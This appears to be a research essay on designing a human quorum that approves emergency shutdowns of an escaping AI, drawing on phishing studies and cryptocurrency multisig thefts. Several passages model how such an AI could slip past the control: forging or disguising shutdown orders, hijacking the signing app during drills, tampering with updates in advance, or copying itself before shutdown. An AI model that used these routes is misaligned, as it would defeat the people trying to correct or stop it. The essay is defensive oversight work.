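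Telling confirmers to distrust urgent messages would achieve much less. Every genuine order to stop an escaping AI will be urgent, so the advice would make confirmers reject more genuine orders along with the forged ones, without improving their ability to tell the two apart (d′).

### Urgent voices

An urgent tone might help a synthetic voice pass as human. *Can You Tell It's AI?* used four scam scripts, each read in a calm and an urgent tone by both a person and a machine. "Human" was the most common answer for all four urgent machine recordings, but for only two of the four calm ones. This is only a hint, since it comes from eight machine clips and 22 listeners.

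The listeners' accuracy was 37.5%, but comparing this with the 50% expected from guessing is misleading because they could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong. A better summary is d′, which was close to zero. Nine of the listeners had taken part in security training, and they still misjudged an average of 9.6 clips out of 16. Many listeners were also very confident in wrong answers.

The study used generic commercial voices, so it does not show whether a confirmer would recognise a fake version of a colleague's voice. It still gives the coalition a reason not to count a frightened voice as evidence. A call can prompt confirmers to look for a signed order, but it should not replace one.

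### Understanding what one signs

A confirmer who receives a real request through the right channel still has to understand it. The closest test of this understanding involves cryptocurrency wallets, programs that hold a user's private keys and ask for approval before signing anything. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, showed six simulated requests to 128 experienced wallet users. Half saw an ordinary wallet screen full of technical data. The others also saw a plain-language explanation with a coloured risk label.

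Average accuracy was 67.9% with the ordinary screen and 84.2% with the explanation. With the ordinary screen, users approved about 35% of the two dangerous requests and only 60% of the two harmless ones (d′ of roughly 0.6). With the explanation, they approved 14% of the dangerous requests and 89% of the harmless ones (d′ of about 2.3). That improvement is several times as large as the harm from either time limit.

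Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. Users with the ordinary screen rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 for every request, including the dangerous ones that a third of them approved. A coalition would therefore learn little by asking confirmers how sure they are.

The improvement might be much smaller for a coalition. The explanations put requests into plain language, but they also labelled dangerous ones as high risk, and many users said they relied on those labels. Every genuine shutdown order is high risk, so genuine and forged orders would carry the same label, and only the plain language would help confirmers. The explanation would also be only as trustworthy as the software that writes it.

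Qin and Duan set no time limit, so it is unknown how much of the benefit would remain under a deadline. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. They report 128 participants, but several of their statistical tests fit a total of about 103. They also report accuracy above 85% on the less risky requests in both groups, which does not fit an approval rate of 60% for harmless ones. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is less certain.

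In a smaller survey of 50 wallet users by Qin and Duan, 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but they rarely looked at details such as the expiry time. If a coalition puts an expiry time in each order to prevent replay, the confirmers' devices and the operators' computers should check it, because busy people will probably skip it.

### Whether drills help

Confirmers would presumably train, and trained people may do much better than the people in these experiments. Tóth and colleagues studied companies where anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January, before the training began, to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year. During the period when new employees were joining, they made up less than a tenth of the staff but about a quarter of the failures.

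Every employee was in the programme, so there was no untrained group for comparison. People also received different emails in different months, so some of the decline may reflect fakes that were easier to spot.

Hydari and colleagues' own data are less encouraging. They followed 19,341 university employees through 17 simulated phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Clicking on a fake link immediately opened a page of advice. Employees who had clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Much of that difference is because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, Hydari and colleagues still estimate that clicking and seeing the advice raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

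The researchers suspect that a mistake without consequences can make people bolder. The effect was stronger when two successive emails used similar tricks, and it largely disappeared when the advice explained how the email had played on emotions or urged people to report such messages. The method depends on statistical adjustment, so the exact numbers are open to dispute, but a coalition should not assume that a confirmer who fails a drill has learnt from it. Drills may be more useful for identifying confirmers who are easy to fool, so that the coalition can replace them before a crisis.

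Both studies also measured only how often staff opened links in fake messages, not how often they ignored genuine ones. Staff who had stopped opening any links would have had a perfect record. A coalition's drills should therefore include genuine orders, so that it can see whether confirmers are getting better at telling genuine orders from forged ones or are just more reluctant to confirm any order.

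### How ants and radiologists pool their judgement

The studies so far tested people one at a time, but a quorum depends on how individual judgements combine. Rock ants (*Temnothorax albipennis*) use a quorum when they move to a new nest. An ant that likes a possible site slowly leads others there, one at a time. Once enough ants are inside, they start carrying nestmates there, which is three times as fast and commits the colony to the move.

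Ants also change their quorum according to how urgent the move is. *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality* (Franks, Stuttard and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier experiments in which colonies used lower quorums in harsh conditions than in mild ones. *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds* (Masuda, O'shea-Wheller and colleagues, 2015) adds that colonies in harsh conditions may accept a worse nest to move sooner. A coalition makes the same trade of accuracy for speed when it lowers k.

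Franks and colleagues removed a wall from the nests of 30 colonies and offered each colony two replacement nests. One was always mediocre. The researchers switched the other between good and poor within each ten-minute cycle by placing a dark filter over its roof and removing it. Colonies reached a quorum of between 4 and 18 ants in 44 of the 60 trials. They chose the changing nest 81% of the time when it was good for three quarters of each cycle, and 33% of the time when it was good for one quarter.

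The colonies could judge average quality because ants gathered in the changing nest while it was good and left when it was poor. A coalition could copy this by letting confirmers withdraw an approval until the quorum is complete. Fake evidence that looks convincing for only five minutes would gain some approvals but might lose them before then. The protection would be weakest when the quorum forms quickly. The coalition would also have to require a signature for each withdrawal, or an adversary could forge withdrawals too.

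Hurrying can also split a colony. Masuda and colleagues mention that colonies whose home has been destroyed move quickly but may end up in more than one nest. A coalition would split in a similar way if operators at some data centres cut the power while others were still waiting for approvals, which would give the AI time to move to the sites still running.

The most important difference is that a forger may have invented the coalition's emergency, while the ants' emergency is real. The ants can feel when their nest has lost a wall, and nobody gains by persuading them that an intact nest is collapsing.

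Pooling judgements also helps people who are looking for something hard to see. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined different radiologists' independent readings of the same mammograms. Under one of their rules, a quorum, a patient needed further tests if a large enough share of the radiologists thought so. The combined decisions caught more cancers than single radiologists did and recalled fewer healthy patients.

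This supports Marshall and colleagues' theory that a well-chosen quorum can reduce both kinds of error at once. But each added person helps less as the group grows. If each reader is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of nine is wrong only 2% of the time, so adding more readers can reduce errors only slightly.

A tumour, however, does not adapt to deceive radiologists, as a forger can adapt to deceive confirmers. Pooling works because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. In Masuda's equations for a colony of unlimited size, the better nest always reaches the quorum first, and wrong choices appear only when chance affects a small group. Adding confirmers does not correct a deception they all share, because their mistakes are then not due to chance.

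### Trained confirmers and forged orders

None of these experiments tested trained confirmers who had to approve or refuse a mix of real and forged orders. Armed forces or banks may have run such tests without publishing them. The closest evidence comes from employees who received fake emails and wallet users who saw fake requests, but neither group had practised for an emergency or had to weigh the risk of approving a forgery against the harm of ignoring a real order.

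A coalition could run the test itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a deadline raises the approval rate for forgeries from 10% to 20%, it would need nearly 200 responses to forged orders with the deadline and as many without. With seven confirmers, that means 28 forged orders with the deadline and 28 without, even if every response is treated as independent. At one forged order a week, the test would last more than a year, and by then AI might produce better forgeries than the ones tested.

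## Thefts from accounts protected by a quorum

Thieves regularly present forged orders to staff at companies that hold cryptocurrency. Many of these companies keep their reserves in accounts that require approval from a quorum of people or machines. The attacker may be a government's hacking unit, and a wrong approval can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The blockchain, a public ledger of every payment, makes thefts hard to hide and records their timing to the second. Banks and armed forces also use quorums, but outsiders seldom hear when one fails.

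The largest of these thefts, according to Randall's *Binance hack* (2026), was the $6.3 billion that hackers took from the exchange Binance in October 2026. It is little evidence of how quorums fail, because Binance's preliminary account describes no quorum that the hackers had to defeat. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that they broke into an internal service that signs transfers. Attackers did get past a working quorum at Bybit, Drift and Chainflip. They broke no cryptography, and each theft exploited a different weakness.

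### Bybit: three signatures on a false screen

On 21 February 2025, the exchange Bybit set out to move some of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from a reserve account that required three signatures. The Star's *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025) describes the chief executive, Ben Zhou, logging on at night to approve what looked like a routine transfer. Half an hour later, the finance chief called to say hackers had got in. Estimates of the loss range from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion.

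The signers viewed and approved transfers on Safe{Wallet}, a website run by another company. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) summarises what Safe and the security firm Mandiant found. On 4 February, a Safe developer downloaded a program that posed as a stock-market simulator, probably because the attackers had recommended it. The attackers used the infected laptop to explore Safe's systems, keeping to the developer's usual schedule, and altered the website's code on 19 February. According to a forensic report quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025), they made the change at 15:29:25 UTC, and Bybit's next transfer was at 14:13:35 two days later, so the altered code went unused for almost 47 hours. The site had clean code again two minutes after the theft, according to Fortune (2025).

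Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) analyzed the altered code in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The code did not affect Safe's other customers. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the code saved a copy of it, sent a different order to the signer's device, and restored the original once the device had signed. The substitute order looked like a transfer but moved no money. Instead, it changed the record that determines which program the account runs, replacing the existing program with the attackers' own. Three signers who thought they were approving a payment had given the attackers control of the account, and the attackers emptied it without another signature.

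The quorum at Bybit failed because the approvers did not see the true order. A higher threshold would not have helped, since seven people reading the same page would all have seen the same false transfer. A coalition would face an equivalent attack if an order displayed as "cut power at site 3" actually replaced the operators' list of public keys.

The signers could also check the order on the screen of a hardware wallet, a small device that holds a private key. A website cannot rewrite that screen. Depending on the model, it would have shown an operation code of 1 instead of 0 and an unfamiliar address, or just an unreadable string. Cyfrin, a company that trains blockchain programmers, quotes Zhou's admission that he did not fully check his device's screen. Bybit (2025) instead stressed that investigators had found no break-in at Bybit itself. It is hard to blame the signers much, because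 Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had approved a legitimate order with the same operation code in January, and Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) argues that most users would have missed the difference.

Trail of Bits, a security firm, describes the rigorous way to check an order. The signer reads it on one computer, compares its hash with the one on the hardware wallet, and decodes the order again on a second computer. This takes several minutes per transaction. If it added five minutes to every reply, the average wait for a 4-of-7 quorum would rise from 15.2 to 20.2 minutes. With the earlier figures (even odds that an order is genuine, damage of 10 per minute of delay and 1,000 per forgery), the check is worth the wait only if a false screen would otherwise fool everybody more than 5% of the time. An AI that has had time to prepare may well succeed that often, but it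 is not obvious that it would.

Rivas and colleagues suggest using an account program that can only make payments, which adds no delay. Such a program could not have carried out the substituted order, whatever the signers saw. A coalition could similarly build equipment that accepts only a few fixed orders, such as opening the breakers at a named site, and does not allow a shutdown approval to be used to change its list of keys.

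### Drift: approvals that never expired

Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. A five-member Security Council controlled the platform, and any two members could approve an administrative change.

The attackers spent about half a year getting to know Drift's staff. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes how they posed as a trading firm from autumn 2025, met staff at conferences, helped to fix small problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. Drift later attributed the operation to North Korean hackers, though those who met staff in person did not seem to be North Korean.

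Solana transactions normally expire a minute or so after signing, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps a signed transaction valid until somebody uses it. According to Four Pillars, a research firm, the attackers set up four accounts for this purpose about nine days before the theft, two of them linked to council members. Two members then unknowingly signed transactions that transferred control of the platform. The attackers had also created a worthless token and inflated its price by trading with themselves. *Drift Protocol Hack (2026)*, a less reliable blog post by Degen Decoded, dates the token's creation to 12 March. On 1 April the attackers submitted the signed transactions, made the platform accept the token as collateral, and borrowed real assets against it. The withdrawals took minutes, and Drift had no timelock that might have interrupted them.

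Accounts differ slightly on how the two members came to sign. Crowell & Moring describe malicious software on staff devices followed by social engineering, while BlockSec (2026), a security company, mentions phishing or misleading requests. Four Pillars considers it likely that the attackers misrepresented what the transactions did, so Drift's signers may have seen a false description, much as Bybit's did.

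Drift replaced its council's signing arrangement on 26 March according to Degen Decoded, though Four Pillars' account implies 27 March. The change came before the theft but did not prevent it, so either the old approvals survived or the attackers collected new ones. A coalition that replaces a confirmer should void everything the old list approved.

If approvals expire, an attacker has to fool enough confirmers at about the same time. Suppose an attacker tries every week to get seven confirmers to sign the same disguised order, and each has a 2% chance of being fooled in any week. If approvals lapse at the end of each week, the chance of getting four in the same week at some point in half a year is about one in 7,200. If approvals never lapse, the chance of collecting four in that time is 31%.

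An expiry time adds no delay unless it is too short. Ninety seconds would be too short for people who take 20 minutes on average to reply. With a limit of an hour, about one genuine order in 5,000 would lapse under the earlier exponential model, though real people reply less regularly than the model assumes. The operators' equipment should enforce the limit and allow no exception like the durable nonce, because an attacker will look for one.

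Crowell & Moring recommend a compulsory wait of 24, 48 or 72 hours before major actions. This would have suited Drift, where the dangerous order changed who ran the platform and was not urgent. Such a wait would be absurd for an order to stop an escaping AI. At 10 a minute, the damage would reach 14,400 in a day, more than the 10,000 assumed earlier for never acting at all. The coalition could still use a long timelock for changes to its keys and thresholds, but then it could not replace a lost device quickly in a crisis.

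The law firm also advises requiring a majority of signers. If each of five members independently had a 10% chance of approving a forgery, requiring three signatures instead of two would cut the risk of a forgery passing from 8.1% to 0.9% and add 6.7 minutes to the average wait, again assuming replies take 20 minutes on average. But the attackers spent those months making their requests look normal. If that had raised each member's chance of signing to 50%, the third signature would only have reduced the risk from 81% to 50%.

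### Chainflip: 150 machines with the same flaw

Chainflip lets people swap currencies that live on different blockchains. Computers called validators hold shares of the keys to its vaults. According to White, who catalogues cryptocurrency failures, it takes 100 of the 150 validators to use a key. On 21 November 2026 an attacker took about $12.6 million, nearly everything in the Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults.

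Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) says that some steps are still unconfirmed, but the outline is fairly clear. At 11:00 UTC on 20 November, the attacker registered as a new validator with the minimum deposit. Seven minutes later, existing validators began accepting connections from the attacker, because a newcomer has to communicate with the others before joining them. The attacker never joined, but apparently used those connections to exploit a flaw in a networking library that the validator software relied on. The flaw let the attacker run code on the validators' machines and copy their key shares. With enough shares, the attacker could sign payments without the network. The first bitcoin left the vault at 06:41 the next morning.

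One flaw let the attacker into all the validators, so this was a common-cause failure. If the validators had failed independently, even an attacker with a 50% chance of breaking into each one would have reached the threshold of 100 out of 150 only about once in 37,000 attempts.

Replacing the keys did not stop the theft either. White reports that Chainflip rotated its key every three days, which defends against a thief who collects shares slowly, but this thief needed less than 20 hours after connecting. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* adds that the thief took the last 10.48 bitcoin about three hours after the emergency keys became active, because the old key still worked on the Bitcoin vault. A coalition that revokes a stolen key must therefore get the revocation to every breaker that accepts the key.

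The remedy is to limit how many confirmers a single fault can affect. If k or more confirmers in a k-of-n quorum share the same software, a flaw in it could let an attacker forge an order. If more than n − k share it, a flaw could let an attacker block an order by crashing their devices. Chainflip should have run each version on at most 99 machines to prevent forgery, and on at most 50 to prevent blocking as well. For a 4-of-7 quorum both limits are three, so the coalition needs at least three kinds of device, with separately written signing software on each.

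This adds no delay when an order arrives, but somebody has to write and test three programs. The programs may also give different results when checking whether an unusual order is valid, so a genuine order could fail. Keeping the private key in a separate chip would have been cheaper and made the shares harder to copy. It would not have been enough alone, because an attacker who controls the machine can use the chip to sign.

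Chainflip's validators were computers that signed automatically, so the theft is not evidence about human judgement. It does show that good judgement gives no protection once an attacker can copy the keys from seven people's phones. THORChain, a network with similar vaults, lost funds to a rarer method. By its account, an attacker joined as an ordinary validator and planted a flaw in their own key material during setup, which later compromised the signing. Careful enrolment in person should make this attack harder against a coalition, whose members do not admit strangers.

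### Patience instead of urgency

None of these attackers seems to have invented an emergency. Bybit's signers approved a transfer of a familiar kind, and Drift's council members dealt with people whom staff had known for months. EconoTimes traces the intrusion behind the Binance theft of 29 October back to an altered software installer in June and a fake job interview in September. Chainflip's attacker was quicker, but needed nobody's approval and may have spent months looking for the flaw.

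Training confirmers to resist pressure would have done little to prevent these thefts. Bybit's signers needed to be told to read the device's screen every time, even when nothing seemed wrong. People find that harder to keep up than being suspicious of a frantic caller.

A coalition has an advantage over an exchange because it hardly ever gives an order. An adversary has no weekly shutdown to hijack, and any request would get a great deal of attention. Regular drills would weaken this advantage. If confirmers sign a practice order every month, an AI that controls the signing app could show them the usual drill while their devices sign a real shutdown, just as Bybit's signers saw what looked like a usual transfer. Separate drill keys that the real breakers reject would prevent this, but a confirmer who has lost the real key might not notice until a real order has to be signed.

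Software updates and replacement phones are also routine, and an adversary could tamper with them long before anyone suspects an escape. Much of the defence therefore has to happen before the first alarm, when there is less need to hurry. An AI may already have finished its slow preparations by the time confirmers are rushing to cut its power.

### Approving the effect instead of the screen

After the Bybit theft, Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* called for companies to validate each transaction through several independent channels. This is hard because the text a device signs is usually written for machines. The Ethereum standard EIP-712 makes wallets show each part of a message with its name, but a part may be a long string containing another instruction. Bybit's signers would have needed to decode that string to learn what the order did.

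Trail of Bits favours a newer standard, EIP-7730, which gives the hardware wallet a small file explaining how to translate a program's instructions. The screen might then show that the user is about to swap 0.5 ether for at least 800 of a dollar-linked currency, instead of a list of raw numbers. The translation happens on the device, so a hacked website cannot change it, and reading one sentence takes seconds instead of minutes. The file is a new target for attackers, because whoever writes it controls the sentence. An exchange needs files for hundreds of programs, and outsiders write these files while the wallet's maker reviews them. A coalition with five possible orders could write its own file and install it on every device at enrolment.

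A wallet of this kind still depends on a person to notice that the sentence is wrong. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026), in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, propose that machines do the checking. A customer confirms the recipient, amount and currency to a separate service, which signs a record of them. When the exchange's main system later asks for a signature, each signer decodes the data it is about to sign and compares its effect with that record. The signer refuses if the two differ or if it cannot decode any part of the data. Changes to the account's rules need a separate approval process, so a customer's payment could not have authorised the order that took over Bybit's account. European payment law already contains a simpler version, under which a bank's authentication code works only for a particular amount and payee.

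For a coalition, the record could come from the person who proposes the shutdown, through a channel that the signing app does not control. A computer could quickly compare it with the decoded order. The scheme also requires every possible quorum to include at least one honest signer that checks independently. In a 4-of-7 quorum, at least four of the seven signers must meet this requirement, because otherwise four people who all rely on the shared app could approve an order without an independent check.

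There is little evidence that the design works. Syed and colleagues tested a program that implements only part of it, using made-up requests. The program rejected all 1,200 bad requests and accepted all 3,000 good ones, which mainly confirms that it follows its own rules. When they gave the attacker control of the service that records the customer's wishes, malicious requests passed, and only a spending cap limited the damage. They do not claim that the design would have stopped the Binance theft.

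Neither the cap nor the rule about unclear orders fits a coalition well. A coalition could limit how many sites one order may shut down, but the AI may be running at more sites than that. Refusing whatever the decoder doesn't understand is safe for a payment, because the customer can request it again, but an unusual escape may require an unusual order. A short list of orders, agreed in advance and broad enough to cover most cases, seems the best compromise.

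Decoding also cannot protect a confirmer who reads the order correctly but believes a fabricated reason for it.

### The attempts nobody records

A company that loses $285 million has to explain the loss, but a signer who notices an odd address and refuses to sign has nothing to announce, and may not even know it was an attack. The public record would therefore look much the same whether thieves had defeated three quorums out of four they tried or three out of a thousand. These thefts show how a quorum can fail, but they cannot be used to estimate the probability that a forgery passes, which a coalition needs to choose its threshold.

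The cases that reach the public are also unusual. The largest targets attract the best attackers, so an ordinary quorum may do better than these did. An AI, though, may be a more capable attacker than any of these thieves. The explanations come partly from victims with a reputation to protect. Bybit emphasised another company's systems in its statement, and Chainflip blamed a flaw in somebody else's software in its report. Both explanations are probably correct, but each draws attention away from the victim's own choices, such as signing without a full check or accepting connections from any newcomer.

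Data on thefts also cover only one of the coalition's two possible errors, approving a forged order. The other is delaying or blocking a payment that the owner wanted, perhaps because two signers are on holiday or somebody has lost a key. The money then stays where it is, nobody writes an incident report, and the blockchain holds no record of the failure.

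## How long quorums take to respond to an attack in progress

Blockchains record how long a group takes to stop a theft in progress. The thief's transfers have timestamps, as does the emergency action that ends them, such as pausing a program or freezing an address. The time between them covers most of what a coalition would have to do when an AI starts to escape: notice, decide, prepare an order and collect approvals.

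### Fifty-two emergency interventions

People used an emergency mechanism in 130 of the 601 incidents where one could have applied, according to Elem and Talmon, who verified the timing and outcome of 52 interventions. Fixed keyholders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an incident. Councils with delegated emergency powers took 60 to 90 minutes, and open votes took days to weeks. Their slowest example is a vote on the Gnosis blockchain, where recovering $9.4 million of frozen money took about 30 days.

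A typical council would barely meet the 97-minute limit given earlier for three confirmations, even if confirmation accounted for all of its response time. Typical keyholders would miss the 9.7-minute limit that applies when damage occurs ten times as fast.

The medians omit any delay between the start of an attack and the first credible alert, which is when Elem and Talmon start timing. When thieves took $625 million from the Ronin bridge in March 2022, nobody noticed for six days, and this method would exclude all six. Elem and Talmon define one interval from the alert to the first attempt at containment, and another from detection to when the pause or freeze takes effect. They call the first interval "time-to-detect", but somebody has already raised the alarm by then, so it must consist largely of checking, deciding and preparing. The published medians do not separate these stages.

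Elem and Talmon also give longer medians for the same cases, grouped by what the intervention affected. The median was 90 minutes for actions against single accounts or features and 114 minutes for actions against whole programs or networks. Keyholders handled 38 of the 52 cases, so one would expect medians closer to 30 minutes. Perhaps the quick cases were mostly freezes of a particular token, which belong to neither group, or perhaps the keyholders' times varied widely. Either way, a coalition that plans on responding within half an hour is probably being optimistic.

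The data also don't show how much delay each extra signature adds, because the categories aren't based on the number of signers. "Fixed keyholders" can mean one person or several who must sign together, while a seven-member emergency group at the company StakeWise counts as a delegated council, so seven confirmers could fall under either heading.

### Why slower groups seem to do better

On Elem and Talmon's measure of success, keyholders averaged 38%, councils 54% and votes 88%. The measure seems to be the share of the money that ended up safe, since they score the Sui case at 73% and validators there froze $162 million of the $220 million stolen.

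The figure for votes comes from only five cases. In two of them, Gnosis and Sui, the money was frozen before the vote, so the voters could take their time. In a third, the lending system Maker (now Sky) changed its settings after a dollar-linked currency lost its fixed price, not after a theft. The other two were Ethereum's 2016 reversal of a theft and a list of blocked addresses on the VeChain network.

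A community can vote on recovering money only if there is still some to recover. The lending protocol Euler lost $197 million in March 2023 because nobody had the power to stop the theft immediately, and it got money back by negotiating with the thief. Elem and Talmon therefore leave Euler out of the votes, and they acknowledge that the 88% reflects recovery more than containment.

The councils' 16-point lead over the keyholders is also weak evidence. With only nine council cases, changing one from complete failure to complete success would move their average by 11 points. Keyholders may also have faced faster thefts. Madhwal and colleagues seem wise to use incidents of this kind only as illustrations and not to estimate typical response times from them.

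An older review, also called *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), covers 181 attacks and accidents in blockchain finance between April 2018 and April 2022. Of 87 victims that could pause their systems, 51 reportedly did so within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour. Responses have probably become faster since then, but it is hard to tell by how much because Elem and Talmon start timing later and use selected cases.

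In the same review, 103 attacks (56%) took more than one transaction, which left time for a rescue. The others finished in a single transaction, which a blockchain carries out completely or not at all, so no quorum can interrupt them, whatever its threshold. A coalition would be in the same position if the AI had finished copying itself before anyone noticed. The coalition would then need a way to act against the copies.

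### Arbitrum: more than two days for one freeze

On 18 April 2026, attackers stole tokens worth about $292 million from Kelp DAO, whose bridge moves assets between blockchains. The bridge relied on a single verifier to check incoming messages, in effect a 1-of-1 quorum. LayerZero, which supplied the technology, blamed the choice of a single verifier, and Kelp replied that this was LayerZero's default.

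About 30,766 ether from the theft, worth $71 million, ended up at an address on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum has a Security Council of 12 members, nine of whom must sign an emergency action. The council moved the ether to an address from which only Arbitrum's governance process can release it.

Arbitrum's Security Council froze the stolen ETH more than two days after the theft. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. Eastern Time on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) came out at 12:26 a.m. Eastern Time that same day, so the council must have acted an hour earlier, on the evening of the 20th. The mistake probably arose because it was already the 21st in UTC.

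Detecting the attack probably took little of that time. By the night of the freeze, LayerZero had released preliminary findings and was arguing with Kelp about who was at fault.

Deciding must have been harder, because the council had to take ether from an address without its holder's consent, and many people use the network because nobody is supposed to be able to do that. In a statement quoted by The Block, Arbitrum said the council had acted with input from law enforcement about the thief's identity and had weighed the security and integrity of the community. Commenters on Arbitrum's forum praised the result but asked when the council may act this way, and one complained that no criteria had been published. If that complaint is correct, the members had to agree on criteria during the emergency.

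The council also lacked a ready-made tool, so Arbitrum's contributors wrote a temporary change to the program on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum. The change added a function that could send a transaction as if it came from any address. The council used it to move the ether out of the thief's address, then restored the original program, all in one step. Each member had good reason to check the code carefully, because a mistake or a hidden addition could have given somebody control of every account on the network.

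Signing was probably quick by comparison. If 12 people each take 20 minutes on average to reply, the earlier formula gives an average wait of about 25 minutes for nine signatures. For signing alone to take two days, the average reply would have to take nearly 38 hours. Arbitrum gives no times for the separate stages, but deciding and preparing very likely accounted for most of the delay.

The council succeeded because the thief left the ether where it was for two days. An escaping AI would be unlikely to wait that long. One commenter on the forum suggested that a response within hours would mean the arrangement had worked well, while a response after days would be a reason to reconsider the council's threshold or its monitoring. By that standard, the threshold or monitoring needs reconsidering, though lowering the threshold would have done little to shorten the time spent writing and checking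 new code.

An open vote would have been even slower. Robby Greenfield, another commenter, pointed out that the lending protocol Aave could not adjust its risk settings in time during the same incident because its voting process was built for deliberation.

### Radiant: less than two hours

The lending protocol Radiant Capital responded much faster in October 2024, when attackers who had compromised signers' hardware wallets stole about $50 million. Elem and Talmon put the start of the attack at 15:46 UTC. Radiant's council paused the protocol on three blockchains, and the attack was over by 17:40, 114 minutes after it began.

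The main difference from Arbitrum is that Radiant could already pause its own program. Its council only had to decide whether to do so, and a mistaken pause would have been easy to reverse. Arbitrum's council was dealing with a theft from somebody else's system and had to devise a method before it could act. Two cases can't show how much of the gap is due to preparation, but it seems unlikely that Radiant would have finished in two hours if it had needed to write the pause function first.

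"Contained" overstates what happened, since Radiant still lost the $50 million. Similarly, in May 2025, Cork Protocol's team and outside specialists paused its remaining markets within about an hour of an alert, but the thief had already emptied the market under attack. A coalition could likewise stop an AI from spreading further but be too late to catch the first copy.

Radiant removed the compromised signers from its list only at 22:10, more than six hours after the attack began. Such a delay matters more to a coalition than to a lender that has already paused, because stolen keys can help approve a forged order or stand-down until the operators stop accepting them. Operators need a quick way to suspend a doubtful key, even if replacing it must wait for a meeting in person. But each suspension leaves fewer people to approve genuine orders, so suspending a key should require more than one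 person.

### Binance: minutes against minutes

Jask (2026), in *Binance's Hot Wallets Drained*, used blockchain records to time the Binance theft of 29 October 2026. The attackers submitted 50 signed authorisations at 20:20:59 UTC, which gave their own program control of one of the exchange's main wallets. They emptied the wallet 3 minutes and 24 seconds later. According to FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), a translation of a report by the security firm Blockaid, that single transaction took about $2.5 billion, and Blockaid's software detected it in less than two minutes.

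Chowdhary (2026) reports in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* that Taylor Monahan, a researcher with a volunteer security group, then contacted Tether. Tether issues a dollar-linked currency and can freeze it at any address. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) lists when Tether and its competitor Circle froze funds.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes after the main withdrawal |
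|---|---|---|
| 20:20:59 | Attackers submit the authorisations | −3.4 |
| 20:24:23 | Main withdrawal | 0 |
| Before 20:27 | Blockaid's software raises an alarm | under 2 |
| By about 20:36 | Ten more wallets start sending money to the attackers | 12 |
| 20:38 | Monahan contacts Tether | 14 |
| About 21:01 | Tether freezes $971 million | 37 |
| About 21:04 | Circle freezes $823 million | 40 |
| 21:15 | Binance publicly acknowledges a possible problem | 51 |

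The attack lasted longer than the four minutes between authorisation and withdrawal. EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) reports that Binance puts the start of the compromise at 20:05. BNN Bloomberg's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) found that the bulk of the theft took about 20 minutes from shortly after 20:00. Chowdhary reports that the attackers had prepared nine days earlier, on 20 October, by using a compromised employee's computer to reach two of Binance's wallet engineers. The four minutes also don't measure how quickly someone can defeat a quorum, because exchanges keep some wallets online so that software can approve withdrawals without a person, as Donnelly explains in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026). But the theft gives a fair picture of how quickly a prepared attacker can move when nobody has to approve the withdrawals.

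Suppose an alarm had sounded at the moment of authorisation, and stopping the withdrawals had required replies from four of seven confirmers, who took 20 minutes each on average. Under the earlier exponential model, four would have replied before the main withdrawal only 1.4% of the time. If the confirmers had been on duty and replied in two minutes on average, that figure would have been about 98%. The real alarm came after the main withdrawal, about ten minutes before the last of the other wallets began to empty. The slower group would have met that deadline 28% of the time, and the group on duty almost always.

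Tether took about 23 minutes after Monahan's message. That is close to the median for fixed keyholders, although Tether could act on its own authority and already had a freeze function. Speed still helped, because the attackers had left large sums in currencies that their issuers could freeze. Chowdhary reports that by 3 November the defenders had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion affected. Nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether. A coalition would have the same problem with a copy of the AI on machines that no member controls, where even an immediate order would have no effect.

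Blockaid's software attributed the attack to a leaked private key within 11 minutes, but that diagnosis may have been wrong. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no evidence of a leaked key and suggested that the attackers had used an engineer's laptop to reach a service that submits withdrawals. The issuers didn't have to settle this before freezing the money. They only needed good reason to believe it was stolen, and they could reverse a freeze if it wasn't. A coalition could similarly save time by agreeing that a temporary pause requires proof that machines are behaving dangerously, but not an explanation of how the AI got in.

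### Which delays preparation can shorten

A coalition could save the most time in preparing the action. Before any crisis, it can write its orders, test the breakers, and let all seven confirmers study the wording. During an emergency they would then check only the site, the time and the evidence. At Arbitrum this might have saved many hours, possibly more than a day. Unsigned orders are also fairly safe to keep, because a thief would learn the coalition's plans but gain no approvals. Orders signed in advance are riskier, as Drift found when its signers were tricked into giving approvals in advance.

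An adversary can also cancel orders signed in advance. The 50 authorisations at Binance used up 50 of the wallet's sequence numbers, and Jask notes that this would have invalidated any transaction already signed with a lower number. A rescue transaction signed in advance for that wallet might therefore have failed when Binance tried to use it. A coalition that numbers its orders should make sure a stolen key cannot use up the numbers.

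Fixed orders would not have been enough at Arbitrum, where the council recovered the ether only because it could use a new method. A coalition might keep a slower procedure for unusual orders, with a higher threshold and more time to check them, and accept that it will often finish too late to stop an attack.

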